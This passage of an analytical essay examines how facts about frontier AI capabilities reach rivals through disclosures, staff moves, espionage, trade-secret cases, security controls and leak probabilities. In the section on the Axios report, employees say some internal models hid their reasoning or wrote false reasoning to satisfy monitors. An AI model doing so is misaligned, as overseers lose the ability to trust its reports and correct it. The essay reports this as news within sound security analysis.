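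The curve may look flat partly because OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz notes a concern that the graph does not correct for this. Suppose a model's total error on a file is 225. If the file contains 250 tokens, the error per token is 0.90. If a new system divides the same file into 225 longer tokens, the error per token rises to 1.00, although the model predicts the file equally well. A competitor that did not account for this might wrongly conclude that pretraining had stalled.

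Pachocki expected "further transformative capabilities" in the range from 0.68 to 0.70 but said that he did not know what they would be, so his forecast conveyed only confidence. He also wrote that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at the earlier scores. The essay links progress in mathematics with progress in cybersecurity, both of which emerged below 0.8, giving some support to treating the proofs as a warning. But Mowshowitz doubts that lower perplexity caused the mathematical gains, because everything about the models was improving over the same period.

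In response, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, announced that the company's MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test set, in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft could make the comparison because OpenAI let it use the private test set and both companies divide text into tokens in the same way. Most rivals could not compare their models with OpenAI's so easily.

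That was a reply to the call for openness. There is no public evidence that the figures led Microsoft or anyone else to train models faster. Anthropic had published no equivalent figures when Mowshowitz wrote. He thought securities law might be the reason, since the company had just sold shares to the public and was in a legally restricted "quiet period" until 14 December. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* noted that Pachocki had not proposed a first limit or a date. Competitors therefore received the information immediately, while the agreement meant to justify its release was still only a proposal.

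### What employees told Axios

On 24 November Mills reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. The article drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources, who said the models were far more powerful than anything on sale and had become difficult, sometimes impossible, to control in tests. Some models hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Employees disagreed about whether to keep future models inside the companies or stop training new ones.

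The employees seem to have wanted to reach the public, lawmakers and their own executives, who they feared would put profits before safety. An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security. In Mills's account, neither spokesperson disputed that the stronger models exist.

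Mills's two dozen sources are harder to dismiss than a single source would be, but they are not independent witnesses in the way Fuchs and Hall were for Moscow, because colleagues may repeat the same rumour. Mills's sources also gave no test scores, so a rival could not tell how large the gap was.

Rivals learned mainly that more capable models existed. The article named reinforcement learning as one cause of the rapid gains, but that direction had been public since o1. Learning about the obstacles may have mattered more. If the leading companies cannot safely sell their best models, a follower has longer to catch up in the market, and coming second is worth more. A cautious follower could instead conclude that it would soon face the same control problems.

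The documented political reaction came from the United States. International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quoted Representative Greg Casar, who wanted the employees to speak to the public directly, and Senator Brian Schatz, who called it indefensible to delay action until the following year. No rival developer or foreign government has publicly attributed a change of plan to the report.

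Chinese companies became more cautious that autumn. In *The AI arms race has a new front*, a Bloomberg Opinion column of 1 December, Thorbecke (2026) reported that Tencent had published an 81-page system card that included outside evaluations, and that Moonshot had reduced the cyber abilities of its latest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Thorbecke attributed the change to debates abroad and growing pressure at home, not to any single disclosure. Alibaba kept the more powerful version of its newest model closed, so outsiders will find it harder to tell how far it is behind American companies.

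## Staff who move between developers and countries

When a researcher changes jobs, the new employer gains what the researcher knows, including things nobody wrote down. A good hire can bring a research direction and much of the method. Everyone else sees only that somebody has left and has to guess why, so a departure is usually weak evidence that a capability is feasible.

### Zippe and the gas centrifuge

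Soviet forces captured the Austrian physicist Gernot Zippe at the end of the Second World War. He spent about ten years in the Soviet Union, much of it with a team of captured German and Austrian specialists who were developing gas centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that separate uranium isotopes. He came home in 1956 without any documents. At a conference in Amsterdam the following year, he realised that Western researchers were well behind his old team. The University of Virginia hired him in 1958, and within about two years he had rebuilt the Soviet machine from memory.

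Zippe brought the kind of tacit knowledge that Soviet bomb designers could not get from stolen documents, and he knew which designs his team had tried and abandoned. His hosts in Virginia could use what he told them because they had worked on centrifuges for decades. One person's memory might not have been enough for a less experienced group.

The United States classified its centrifuge research in 1960, when reports on Zippe's work were already circulating. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examined centrifuge programmes in some twenty countries and concluded that small teams with modest resources could build basic machines, often without foreign help. Teams that started after 1960 could know that a fairly simple design worked and roughly what it looked like. Kemp's history suggests that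 competent engineers who know that much can develop the remaining skill themselves, so Zippe probably saved the Americans time but was not essential to everyone who followed.

### What a researcher remembers

An AI researcher who leaves a company with no files still remembers unpublished results, which projects the company expanded, and roughly how it trained its models. The exact settings and the code are harder to remember. A new employer can therefore learn from the researcher that a capability is possible and which direction the company pursued, but only part of the method.

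Failures are easy to remember and may be the most valuable knowledge a new hire brings. In the earlier example of a rival with eight possible routes, a blind search takes 13.5 months on average. If a new hire remembers that five of the routes failed, the rival has three left to test, which takes six months on average. This saves 7.5 months, even though nobody has told the rival which route works. The hire can have this effect without describing the failures, because a researcher can steer a team away from a bad idea just by showing no enthusiasm for it.

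Staff who remember a method failing can also mislead a new employer. A researcher who had left DeepSeek after its reinforcement learning method failed on small models could have honestly told a new employer that the method was useless.

The best measurements of what firms learn from hiring come from the semiconductor industry, where researchers can follow engineers through their patents. *Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks* (Paul Almeida and Bruce Kogut, 1999) found that knowledge tended to stay within regions where engineers moved between local firms. *Learning-by-Hiring* (Jaeyong Song, Almeida and Geraldine Wu, 2003) studied engineers who left American companies for foreign ones. It found that a firm was more likely to build on a recruit's earlier work if the recruit's expertise was far from its own and if the recruit worked outside its core business.

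If the same holds in AI, a company entering a field should gain more from a hire than a frontier developer whose staff already do similar work. But patents record only successful inventions that a company chose to disclose, so these studies miss failures and much of the tacit knowledge.

### Anthropic, Meta and Tencent

Former OpenAI staff, including people who had worked on GPT-3, founded Anthropic in early 2021. By one informed guess, they had matched GPT-3 internally about six months later. That is slightly longer than the four months Cottier allowed for an experienced developer, but the founders also had to raise money and set up a company. They needed no proof that GPT-3 was possible because some of them had helped build it. The public could not use an Anthropic model until 2023, so anyone who waited for a product would have learned well over a year late that Anthropic could match GPT-3.

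In 2025 Meta recruited heavily from OpenAI and other competitors, and made the former OpenAI researcher Shengjia Zhao chief scientist of its new AI laboratory. The San Francisco Standard's *xAI sues former engineer, alleging he stole trade secrets* reported that some offers in the wider contest for researchers reached nine figures, paid over several years. Meta was more likely paying for judgement about large training runs than for the knowledge that reasoning models worked, since DeepSeek had already published a recipe for one. If a run costs $1 billion, a researcher who makes it ten percentage points less likely to fail is worth about $100 million, even if they bring no secrets.

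Yao Shunyu worked on AI agents at OpenAI before moving to Tencent, which had more to learn than OpenAI did. Tencent named him its chief AI scientist in December 2025. Some of the direction he could offer was already public. In his essay *The Second Half*, he had argued that reinforcement learning now worked across many tasks and that choosing and testing the right problems mattered more than inventing new training methods. A company can still gain a great deal from someone who knows which published ideas to take seriously. There is no public evidence that Yao took confidential information to Tencent.

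### What outsiders can infer

| What outsiders see | What it may tell them | Grade of information | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company pays enormous sums for specialists in one technique | the company expects the technique to work | weak direction | a bidding war over very few people |
| A group leaves to start a company | the group thinks it can repeat or improve on its old work | weak existence | a quarrel over pay, safety or control |
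| A well-known researcher joins a company new to the field | the company intends to compete | none, only intention | the company wants publicity |
| A government restricts researchers' travel | officials think the researchers know something valuable | weak existence | fear that they will emigrate |

All four resemble the missing fission papers that Flerov noticed, and are just as easy to misread. They are more useful together. For example, if several specialists in one technique leave different companies for the same start-up, a rival may reasonably suspect that the technique is further along than published papers suggest.

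### xAI, Xuechen Li and OpenAI

Li joined Elon Musk's xAI in early 2024 as one of roughly 20 early engineers on its Grok model. The San Francisco Standard reported that, according to xAI's lawsuit, he copied confidential documents to a personal system in July 2025 after accepting a job at OpenAI. xAI says that he tried to hide the copying by deleting logs and renaming files, then admitted it verbally and in a handwritten document. It also claims that the material could save a competitor billions of dollars and years of work, but xAI is seeking damages and no court has assessed that estimate.

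Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California granted a temporary restraining order against Li on 2 September 2025. The *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) barred him from any role in generative AI at OpenAI or another competitor, and from discussing generative AI with anyone who worked for them, until xAI had confirmed the deletion of its information. The ban on discussion covered what Li remembered, but it was to end once the files were deleted, even though he would still remember what he knew.

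OpenAI withdrew its job offer, so Li never started there. The order was temporary and did not settle whether he had stolen anything. In June 2026, reports of the litigation still described the theft as xAI's allegation.

xAI sued OpenAI separately and lost. It pointed out that eight of its engineers and executives had left for OpenAI at around the same time, and said that two of them, Li and Jimmy Fraiture, had taken source code. OpenAI replied that Fraiture had deleted whatever he had downloaded before he joined. Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 but allowed xAI to try again. According to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), she found that xAI had still not shown that OpenAI induced Li to disclose secrets, or that its engineers knew he might have done so. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*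 (2026) reported that her June ruling gave xAI no further chance to amend its complaint.

Lin said that employers routinely ask candidates about past projects. It is hard to judge an engineer without such questions, but truthful answers may reveal what a competitor has tried and how well it worked. A company can therefore learn from an interview which approaches are worth pursuing, even if it never hires the person.

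### Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, was convicted after uploading confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. At his trial, prosecutors presented evidence about more than 2,000 pages. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the material covered Google's AI chips, its networking equipment and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Like many of the papers Soviet spies collected, it concerned the equipment needed to work at scale, and it contained no finished model.

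While still at Google, Ding founded a Chinese company, Zhisuan, that planned to build systems for training large models. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a company document in which Zhisuan claimed experience with Google's platform of ten thousand chips and wrote that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". According to Bloomberg Law's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial*, Ding also told investors that he was one of ten people in the world who could replicate Google's system.

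Investors already knew that large clusters of AI chips were possible. They presumably doubted that a new Chinese company could build one, and the founder's background was meant to reassure them. Investors can therefore treat a founder's employment history as evidence that a project is feasible, even when they already know the technology is possible.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires proof that he knew or intended that a foreign government would benefit. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions. The judge found no indication at trial that any of Ding's Chinese colleagues belonged to the government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). Ding had applied to a government-backed programme that recruits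 technologists in late 2023, but the charges depended on his intent when he took the files, months earlier.

The trade-secret convictions stand, although Ding is appealing. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to a day less than twelve months in prison, above the standard range of zero to six months, and called the theft "systematic" and "brazen". *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026) reports that the State Department imposed sanctions in October on five Chinese entities connected with him.

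Prosecutors did not have to prove that anybody had built a system from Google's files, so the verdict does not show how much time the theft might have saved.

### Spies on the payroll

In October 2026 federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had joined OpenAI the year before. Prosecutors say he hid a microphone behind a television in a conference room used mostly by executives. They have charged him with illegal recording, which carries up to five years in prison, and his lawyer says Alfozan will fight the charge. Hindustan Times' *FBI Explores Espionage Case Against Saudi OpenAI Suspect* reported that investigators were considering an espionage charge but might not bring one. Prosecutors also say that a member of the Saudi royal family had tried to recruit him for an AI project. Investigators think he may have planned to offer the Saudi government information it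 had never requested, so their espionage theory does not depend on the recruitment attempt.

The same month, Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic before resigning in September, told a podcast that China already had spies inside both companies. He said he was "90%" sure. He also argued that a lead over China is worth little if China can steal the results whenever it likes. 聯合新聞網's *Anthropic前研究員警告：中國在美國兩大AI巨頭安插間諜*, a Taiwanese report on the interview, noted that he gave no evidence. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, called the claim really irresponsible.

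Coxon could be right without knowing of any particular spy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one employee in 3,000 secretly works for a foreign government. A company with 6,000 employees would then have an 86 per cent chance of employing at least one. There are precedents in the United States, where Fuchs and Hall spied at Los Alamos. But a company can't tell from such an estimate whom to investigate, and the estimate encourages colleagues to suspect every Chinese researcher in the building. Triolo's objection to a public statement of near-certainty is fair, but it doesn't show that the risk is small.

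Lohn (2026) stated the risk more carefully in testimony to a US government commission on China. He said that many American AI companies were relative upstarts with little experience of sophisticated espionage, and that China had long used talent programmes to recruit people with specialised knowledge. Most people recruited openly through such programmes are just changing jobs, which is legal, and only some take anything they shouldn't.

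### Contracts and trade-secret law

A non-compete clause bars employees from joining a rival for a set period after they leave. It is the only contract that keeps what they remember, as well as their files, from a competitor during that time. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, has refused to enforce these clauses against ordinary employees since the nineteenth century.

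California's courts have also rejected an argument that employers can make in some other states, that a former employee will inevitably use their secrets in a similar new job. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a law firm's analysis of the xAI case, explains that Californian judges regard this argument as a de facto non-compete, which the state bans. An employer in California must show that the rival actually acquired, disclosed or used a secret.

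Some evidence of what non-competes do comes from Michigan, which repealed its ban on them in 1985, apparently by accident. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming found in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (2009) that inventors there then changed employers about 8 per cent less often than inventors in comparable states. In a later study, Marx, Jasjit Singh and Fleming found that enforcing non-competes also led inventors to move to states that did not enforce them. If a Californian developer wanted such clauses, the best researchers could refuse to work under them.

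With paid leave, an employer keeps paying departing staff for several months while they stay away from competitors. In 2025 Business Insider reported that Google DeepMind had used non-compete agreements of up to a year for some staff in Britain and continued to pay them. Open-weight models are only months behind closed ones, so much of a researcher's knowledge of current projects would be out of date after a year, but knowledge of failures lasts longer. Soviet officials normally moved captured specialists to less sensitive work for some years before letting them go, but Zippe still rebuilt his centrifuge after his release.

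Paid leave is fairer than an unpaid ban, but it still keeps some of the most capable people out of research, including safety research. A short period of leave that applies equally to everyone with access to a sensitive project seems easier to defend than a year for the whole staff.

Trade-secret law works best against people who copy files, because copying leaves logs and a court can order somebody to return a document. In principle, the law can also protect information about what failed. But a developer would have to show that a competitor avoided an experiment because of something a new employee said, and there is almost no evidence of an experiment that never took place.

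Even stolen code is hard to trace once a company has used it to train a model. Beck Reed Riden suggests that courts might rely on circumstantial evidence, as one did in 2019 when the self-driving car company WeRide sued a firm started by its former chief executive. The new firm showed advanced driving abilities ten weeks after another employee left WeRide, and an expert said that nobody could have developed them independently in that time. It had also mounted its radar in the same unusual place as WeRide. The judge granted a preliminary injunction.

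Matching a competitor's capability quickly is weaker evidence of theft in AI. A court that knew only that DeepSeek's R1 came out 130 days after OpenAI's o1 might have inferred theft, but DeepSeek had published R1's main algorithm before o1 appeared.

### Vetting

Coxon also called for mandatory background checks and perhaps hiring restrictions like those in the aerospace industry, according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*. Xataka On's *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence Is Reigniting an Old Concern*, citing the Financial Times, reported that Google and OpenAI had tightened their recruitment checks.

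Vetting can find false employment records, undisclosed businesses and debts that make someone easy to pressure, but it is much less reliable at finding a person who has not yet decided to steal. Ding began uploading files three years after Google hired him, and Chhabria's ruling does not settle when he first thought of helping anyone in China. Checks on his outside business interests during his employment might have had a better chance of catching him than a check at hiring. Prosecutors say he hid his ties to two Chinese companies from Google and had an intern scan his identity card to make it look as if he was at the office.

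Screening also flags many innocent people when spies are rare. At the invented company from earlier, which has 6,000 employees and two spies, a check that finds 90% of spies but wrongly flags 5% of honest employees would flag about 300 honest people. If managers then quietly moved everyone flagged to less sensitive work, they would damage the careers of about 300 honest people to stop at most two spies.

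Using nationality as a shortcut would be worse. According to figures from the think tank MacroPolo, cited by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, 38 per cent of the top AI researchers working in the United States are from China and 37 per cent are American. MacroPolo assigns researchers to countries by where they took their first degree, so its figures do not show how many are Chinese citizens. They also do not show how many work at frontier developers. Even so, American companies could not exclude Chinese researchers without losing much of the talent that gives them their lead, and some of those researchers would go to work for Chinese competitors. American law also restricts discrimination by national origin.

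The aerospace rules would not have stopped the best-known suspects either. American export controls generally treat lawful permanent residents like citizens, and both Ding and Alfozan were permanent residents when they committed, or allegedly committed, the acts they were charged with. Hall, the Los Alamos spy, was born in New York. Checking everyone with access to the most sensitive material would be fairer than a nationality rule and would probably catch more leaks.

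Vetting also misses employees who stay in their jobs but talk to a stranger. The Straits Times' *Britain accuses China of using academics to spy on AI* reported that in June 2026 security agencies in Britain, the United States and three allied countries warned that Chinese spies were using online job platforms to recruit people. A spy posing as a recruiter can ask the questions about past projects that Lin called routine, and a flattered engineer may answer them. Teaching staff to recognise such approaches is cheap and does not discriminate against anyone.

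### Beijing's travel limits

Semafor reported that Beijing was restricting foreign travel by AI staff at Alibaba and DeepSeek, much as it does for nuclear scientists. According to CNA's *The new frontier in the US-China AI race*, the Chinese authorities also reportedly stopped two founders of the AI start-up Manus from leaving the country while reviewing the company's sale to Meta. American companies could not impose such travel restrictions on their staff.

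Where DeepSeek's researchers trained helps explain the limits. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025), Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford University's Hoover Institution traced the careers of more than 200 researchers who wrote the company's papers. More than half had never left China to study or work, and only about a quarter had spent time at an American institution. DeepSeek therefore did not depend mainly on researchers returning from the United States. The finding is weaker evidence that DeepSeek learned little from America, since its staff could read American papers and use open-source code, and a few returnees may have taught many others. But a government whose own universities produce such researchers has good reason to fear losing them.

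A travel ban keeps tacit knowledge in the country more reliably than any contract, but it can also drive away the people it is meant to keep. Semafor, citing Bloomberg, noted that the restrictions could make it harder for Chinese companies to retain prized engineers, some of whom can find work with domestic rivals that aren't under the same rules. Young researchers may avoid a company if joining it means giving up foreign conferences, or may leave China before they know enough to be barred from travelling.

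Li Yaqi, who studies the two countries' AI industries at the S Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, told CNA that as movement of staff slows, "what stops moving is the tacit layer". She also warned that each country would understand the other less well. Travel can supply that understanding, as it did for Zippe, who learned only in Amsterdam that the West was behind. A government that hears little from the other side may overestimate its rival's lead and speed up its own programme, or miss a real lead.

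## Security controls for facts about capabilities

Most guidance on AI security is about protecting files, especially model weights. Stealing weights requires finding them, getting past the defences around them and copying an enormous file undetected, whereas it takes only one sentence to tell a rival that a new training method works.

Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* summarises the best-known guidance, a 2024 report by RAND, an American research organisation. The RAND report identified 38 ways to attack model weights and defined five levels of security. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) has begun to turn the strictest level into a standard for AI data centres. But even a perfectly secure data centre would not stop staff from mentioning in conversation what its model can do.

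RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) applies the five levels to the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. It lists 44 ways to obtain such knowledge without permission. Six are new, and most of those involve watching or listening to people, such as reading a screen over an engineer's shoulder. The report uses "insight" to mean direction or method. It covers the fact that something works in much less detail, though many of the same measures would help to protect that fact.

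### RAND's five levels

RAND matches each level to the strength of attacker it should stop. Each level also requires everything from the levels below it. The last column lists the measures that would help protect a fact somebody can say aloud.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Measures that also protect facts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | an amateur with a few days and $1,000 | private copies of models for internal testing |
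| 2 | a skilled hacker with a few weeks and $10,000 | sharing research only with teams that need it; exit procedures for leavers; training in what not to say |
| 3 | ten professionals with several months and $1 million, or an insider | sensitivity labels, code names and access lists; screens that nobody can read through a window |
| 4 | 100 specialists with a year, $10 million and a state behind them | review of publications and social media; soundproof rooms; travel rules |
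| 5 | 1,000 specialists with years, $1 billion and a state behind them | no remote work; nobody in more than one of the most secret projects; living quarters on site |

Levels 1 and 2 are ordinary good practice, which RAND thinks most frontier developers may already follow. Staff begin to notice the restrictions at level 3. Levels 4 and 5 would change how a company works day to day, and could require government help and years of preparation.

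The value of an insight does not indicate how easily a company can protect it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, whose central idea is so compact that someone could learn it by overhearing a phone call.

The order in which RAND's security levels introduce controls is better suited to preventing theft than to keeping rivals from learning that a capability is possible. Review of publications and social media appears only at level 4, along with soundproof rooms, even though rivals can read public announcements without any spying. A developer worried about confirming a capability should review its announcements well before it soundproofs its offices, and the review costs far less.

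The levels also depend on the judgement of 20 experts, only one of whom RAND counted as a specialist in AI research. The experts broadly agreed that the strictest measures would slow research, but disagreed about whether the protection justified the delay. Some computer security experts doubted the value of advanced physical measures, which most of the experts from intelligence work considered essential. A panel with more AI researchers might have given more weight to the delay.

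### How facts get out

RAND notes that outsiders can partly infer a new model's design without a leak, using its published benchmark results, its answers and the time it takes to reply. The table covers eight channels and gives a control for each, though none of the controls closes its channel completely.

| Channel | What a rival can learn | Control | What still leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research papers | direction, often method | review before publication | the choice of subject, and any sudden gap |
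| Release facts and benchmark scores | existence, and the size of the advance | ranges instead of exact scores | customers run their own tests |
| Prices and speed | roughly how large or costly the model is | broad price tiers; less technical data in the product | anybody with an account can time the replies |
| Compute purchases | how much the developer expects from scale | general-purpose contracts, signed early | suppliers talk, and buildings are visible |
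| Job adverts | direction | adverts for general roles | what interviewers tell candidates |
| Contractors | project names, sometimes method | divided tasks and neutral names | a breach at the contractor |
| Internal chat | existence, direction and method | separate channels and automatic deletion | copies in other software |
| Silence | that there may be something to hide | publication on a fixed schedule | staff moves and rumours |

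Prices, purchases and job adverts are hard to control because the company needs outsiders to see them. If a job advert is vague enough to hide the research behind it, the right specialists may not apply. Papers are much easier to control because the company decides when to publish them. Security for contractors and internal chat depends on other companies, and it failed for both at Anthropic in 2026.

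### Anthropic's Slack messages

In October 2026 Cathedral, a security start-up founded by former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, said it had broken into Anthropic's systems. It was taking part in Anthropic's programme that pays outsiders to find security flaws. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Cathedral's researchers failed for several days before their AI agents found a way in through other companies' business software in less than 12 hours. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and messages on Slack, the chat service Anthropic's staff use. Inc. Russia, summarising The Washington Post's original report, adds that some of the messages discussed Anthropic's advanced models.

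Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems. It said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had cut off access the same day. It also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and hiding part of what it had done. Both companies had a financial interest in how the incident was described, since Cathedral sells cyber defence to the American government and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. Alex Stamos, by then head of security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings and called them serious.

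Anthropic's main reassurance was that Cathedral had reached no source code or model weights. But a rival could also learn from chat messages and meeting transcripts, where staff tell each other that an experiment has worked, and from job offers, which can show which specialists a company is suddenly willing to overpay. Press accounts don't describe what staff wrote about the models in the messages, so outsiders can't tell whether they revealed anything important about capabilities. Inc. Russia reports no sign that anyone else had used the same flaws.

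Security researchers quoted in Independent en Español's *Startup de inteligencia artificial logra hackear a Anthropic* called the break-in a basic failure in third-party software. Mowshowitz, who thought it was the scariest hack of recent weeks, wrote that OpenAI, like Anthropic, relies mainly on Slack because neither company has had time to find something better.

OpenAI had a similar problem in July. Mint's *Hackers used Anthropic’s Claude to break into OpenAI* describes how researchers from the security company Hacktron got into OpenAI's systems through the service that hosts its public discussion forum. They could read files in a software repository that, according to people familiar with it, holds OpenAI's algorithmic secrets but probably not its weights. Cathedral could have learned mostly that things worked, but access to this repository could also have revealed OpenAI's methods. The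 researchers said they stopped once they realised what they could reach, and OpenAI found only "limited reads".

A contractor was the weak point when a small group gained access to Mythos Preview without permission in April. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, citing Bloomberg, reports that one member worked for a company under contract to Anthropic. The group guessed where Anthropic hosted the model, partly from how it had named earlier models, which they knew from a breach at Mercor, a firm that recruits people to give feedback on AI models. Anthropic could have removed that clue with almost no effort by using random names.

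### Sorting facts and limiting who knows them

A developer can't guard every fact equally, and sorting facts by grade is a reasonable first way to decide which ones matter. Under this approach, the developer of Mythos Preview would have announced what the model could do (existence), withheld its size and the fact that a research advance had improved it (direction), and shared the advance itself (method) only with the people working on it.

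RAND suggests sorting information by other properties too, including how many people need it and how long it will stay valuable. Some information loses its value quickly. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed conjecture about how long computers need to solve certain hard problems, is false. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic posted its own refutation and dated the discovery to 16 October. If one company had kept its result secret, it would have gained very little before the other published.

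Hiding a whole project is harder than hiding a detail of it. RAND's level 3 calls for code names and a written list of the people who may know each project. With the list, colleagues don't have to guess who is cleared, and the code name lets an accountant pay bills without learning what they are for. Colleagues will still notice when three reinforcement learning specialists stop attending their usual meetings. A company can make such absences less revealing by regularly moving people between projects, though this disrupts the projects somewhat.

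Access to test results needs its own limits, because a score alone can prove that something works. One arrangement would let testers see only the tasks they run, while a small group combines the results. Product managers would learn only the decision, such as whether to release the model, and safety staff would see everything. Software can undo this separation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal AI assistant with wide access to company files may repeat restricted information to people who aren't allowed to see it.

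Limits on scores would not have stopped employees from telling Axios in November that stronger models existed, since they gave no scores. A company also should not want its controls to silence every such warning. RAND includes whistleblower protection as early as level 2.

### Conjecture's policy

Conjecture, a small AI safety company in London, published its internal policy on dangerous information in 2022. The policy treats anything that might speed up the development of very capable AI as a hazard. Its examples include code and techniques that make training faster, as well as letting outsiders know that Conjecture has used a published technique for this purpose, or is even interested in one. Conjecture doesn't want to draw attention to the technique. Few companies have stated so plainly that revealing such a fact can do harm.

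At Conjecture, an engineer on an open project who has an idea that might make training faster takes it to the project's leader or the company's coordinator for hazardous information. Anybody may ask the coordinator to make a new project secret, and the coordinator agrees by default. Conjecture then lists everyone who knows about the project and moves existing notes to a folder that only those people can open. They should discuss the project aloud and avoid writing about it where possible. Adding a colleague requires telling all the current members, any of whom can object, and the coordinator makes the final decision.

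Making the work public takes much longer. Every member of the project and the coordinator must first agree to share it with a named group. Publication then needs everyone in the project to agree, along with a strong majority of trusted outsiders. Conjecture was still recruiting these outsiders when it published the policy. Anyone who leaks deliberately, including senior managers, loses their job, but Conjecture promised to be lenient about honest mistakes so that people would report them quickly.

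The coordinator was Connor Leahy, Conjecture's chief executive, who in 2019 had nearly released his own copy of GPT-2. He had access to every secret in the company, which made him the best target for a rival. The policy is meant to prevent accidents rather than stop spies, and other rules cover computer security.

Conjecture also describes the drawbacks of secrecy. It says that 99 per cent of ideas are "brain food" rather than solutions, and are useful only because somebody else hears them. Its staff were mostly young immigrants whose colleagues were also their friends, so a person who had only secret work could become isolated, and lonely people are more likely to reveal secrets. Conjecture therefore considered giving people some work they could discuss openly. It doesn't mention that, under a rule against writing things down, somebody may well repeat a failed experiment once the people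 who remember it have left.

### How long a secret lasts

Conjecture based its lists on the chance that everyone in a group keeps every secret. If each of 30 people has a 99 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that all of them do is 74 per cent. At 95 per cent each, it falls to 21 per cent.

The same calculation can include time. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows a fact has a 0.1 per cent chance of disclosing it in any month, independently of everyone else. The probability that n people keep it for t months is

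0.999^(n × t).

| People who know | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 97% | 91% | 84% | 70% |
| 100 | 90% | 74% | 55% | 30% |
| 500 | 61% | 22% | 5% | 0.25% |

If 500 people know the secret, it has an even chance of lasting about six weeks, compared with almost two years if only 30 people know it. Restricting access therefore delays a leak, and the developer has to decide beforehand how it wants to use the extra time.

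The figure of 0.25 per cent holds only if the company knows its monthly rate. Suppose instead that the rate is equally likely to be 0.01 per cent or 0.19 per cent, depending on how discreet the staff are. The average is still 0.1 per cent, but 500 people now have a 27 per cent chance of keeping the secret for a year. A large company might therefore keep a secret much longer than the table suggests, though it would be unwise to count on it.

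The table is too pessimistic because a disclosure also has to reach a rival who believes it. But the table omits leaks that don't come from an employee talking. The accidental leak about Mythos Preview came only 30 days after staff began using an early version.

### Review and planned delay

In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* (2023), Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues looked at how biology, cybersecurity and nuclear research handle dangerous findings and proposed three controls for AI companies. Before a paper or model is released, its creators would fill in a questionnaire about catastrophic risks. A board that includes safety and security staff would then review it. The company would date each finding it withholds and store it in a private archive, so researchers could later prove they found it first.

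The archive is a clever idea because researchers often publish for fear that somebody else will get the credit. Anthropic did something similar when it published cryptographic hashes of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found. But publishing a hash on the day of discovery gives a small hint that there is a result, so a developer that wants to hide the result's existence has to keep the hash private too or have an outsider hold it.

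The review can protect facts about capabilities only if it covers more than papers. Price lists, conference talks, job adverts and executives' posts can also reveal too much. The reviewer should ask which grade of information each sentence gives away and whether the intended readers need it.

Wasil and colleagues argue that a company that is unsure whether to publish a fact should wait, because it can publish the fact later but can't take it back once published. The decision to wait is reversible, but some effects of the delay are permanent. For example, defenders who learn of a new kind of attack four months late have lost four months of time to prepare.

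A planned delay works best when the company sets its end in advance. It might decide to publish after four months, or as soon as somebody else demonstrates the same capability. Without a set end, staff argue again over every postponement, and those who expected to publish grow frustrated. The delay slows rivals only until the fact leaks or another developer reveals it. At the rate assumed above, a fact that 500 people know would stay secret through a four-month delay about 14 per cent of the time.

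Developers have only partly described how they decide what to reveal about capabilities. Wasil and colleagues cite a 2023 post in which Anthropic said it rarely published capabilities work, to avoid speeding up AI progress. OpenAI gave competitive advantage as one reason for hiding o1's reasoning. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic told outside reviewers more about the research advance than it told the public. None of these is a published rule on who reviews a claim about capabilities before release.

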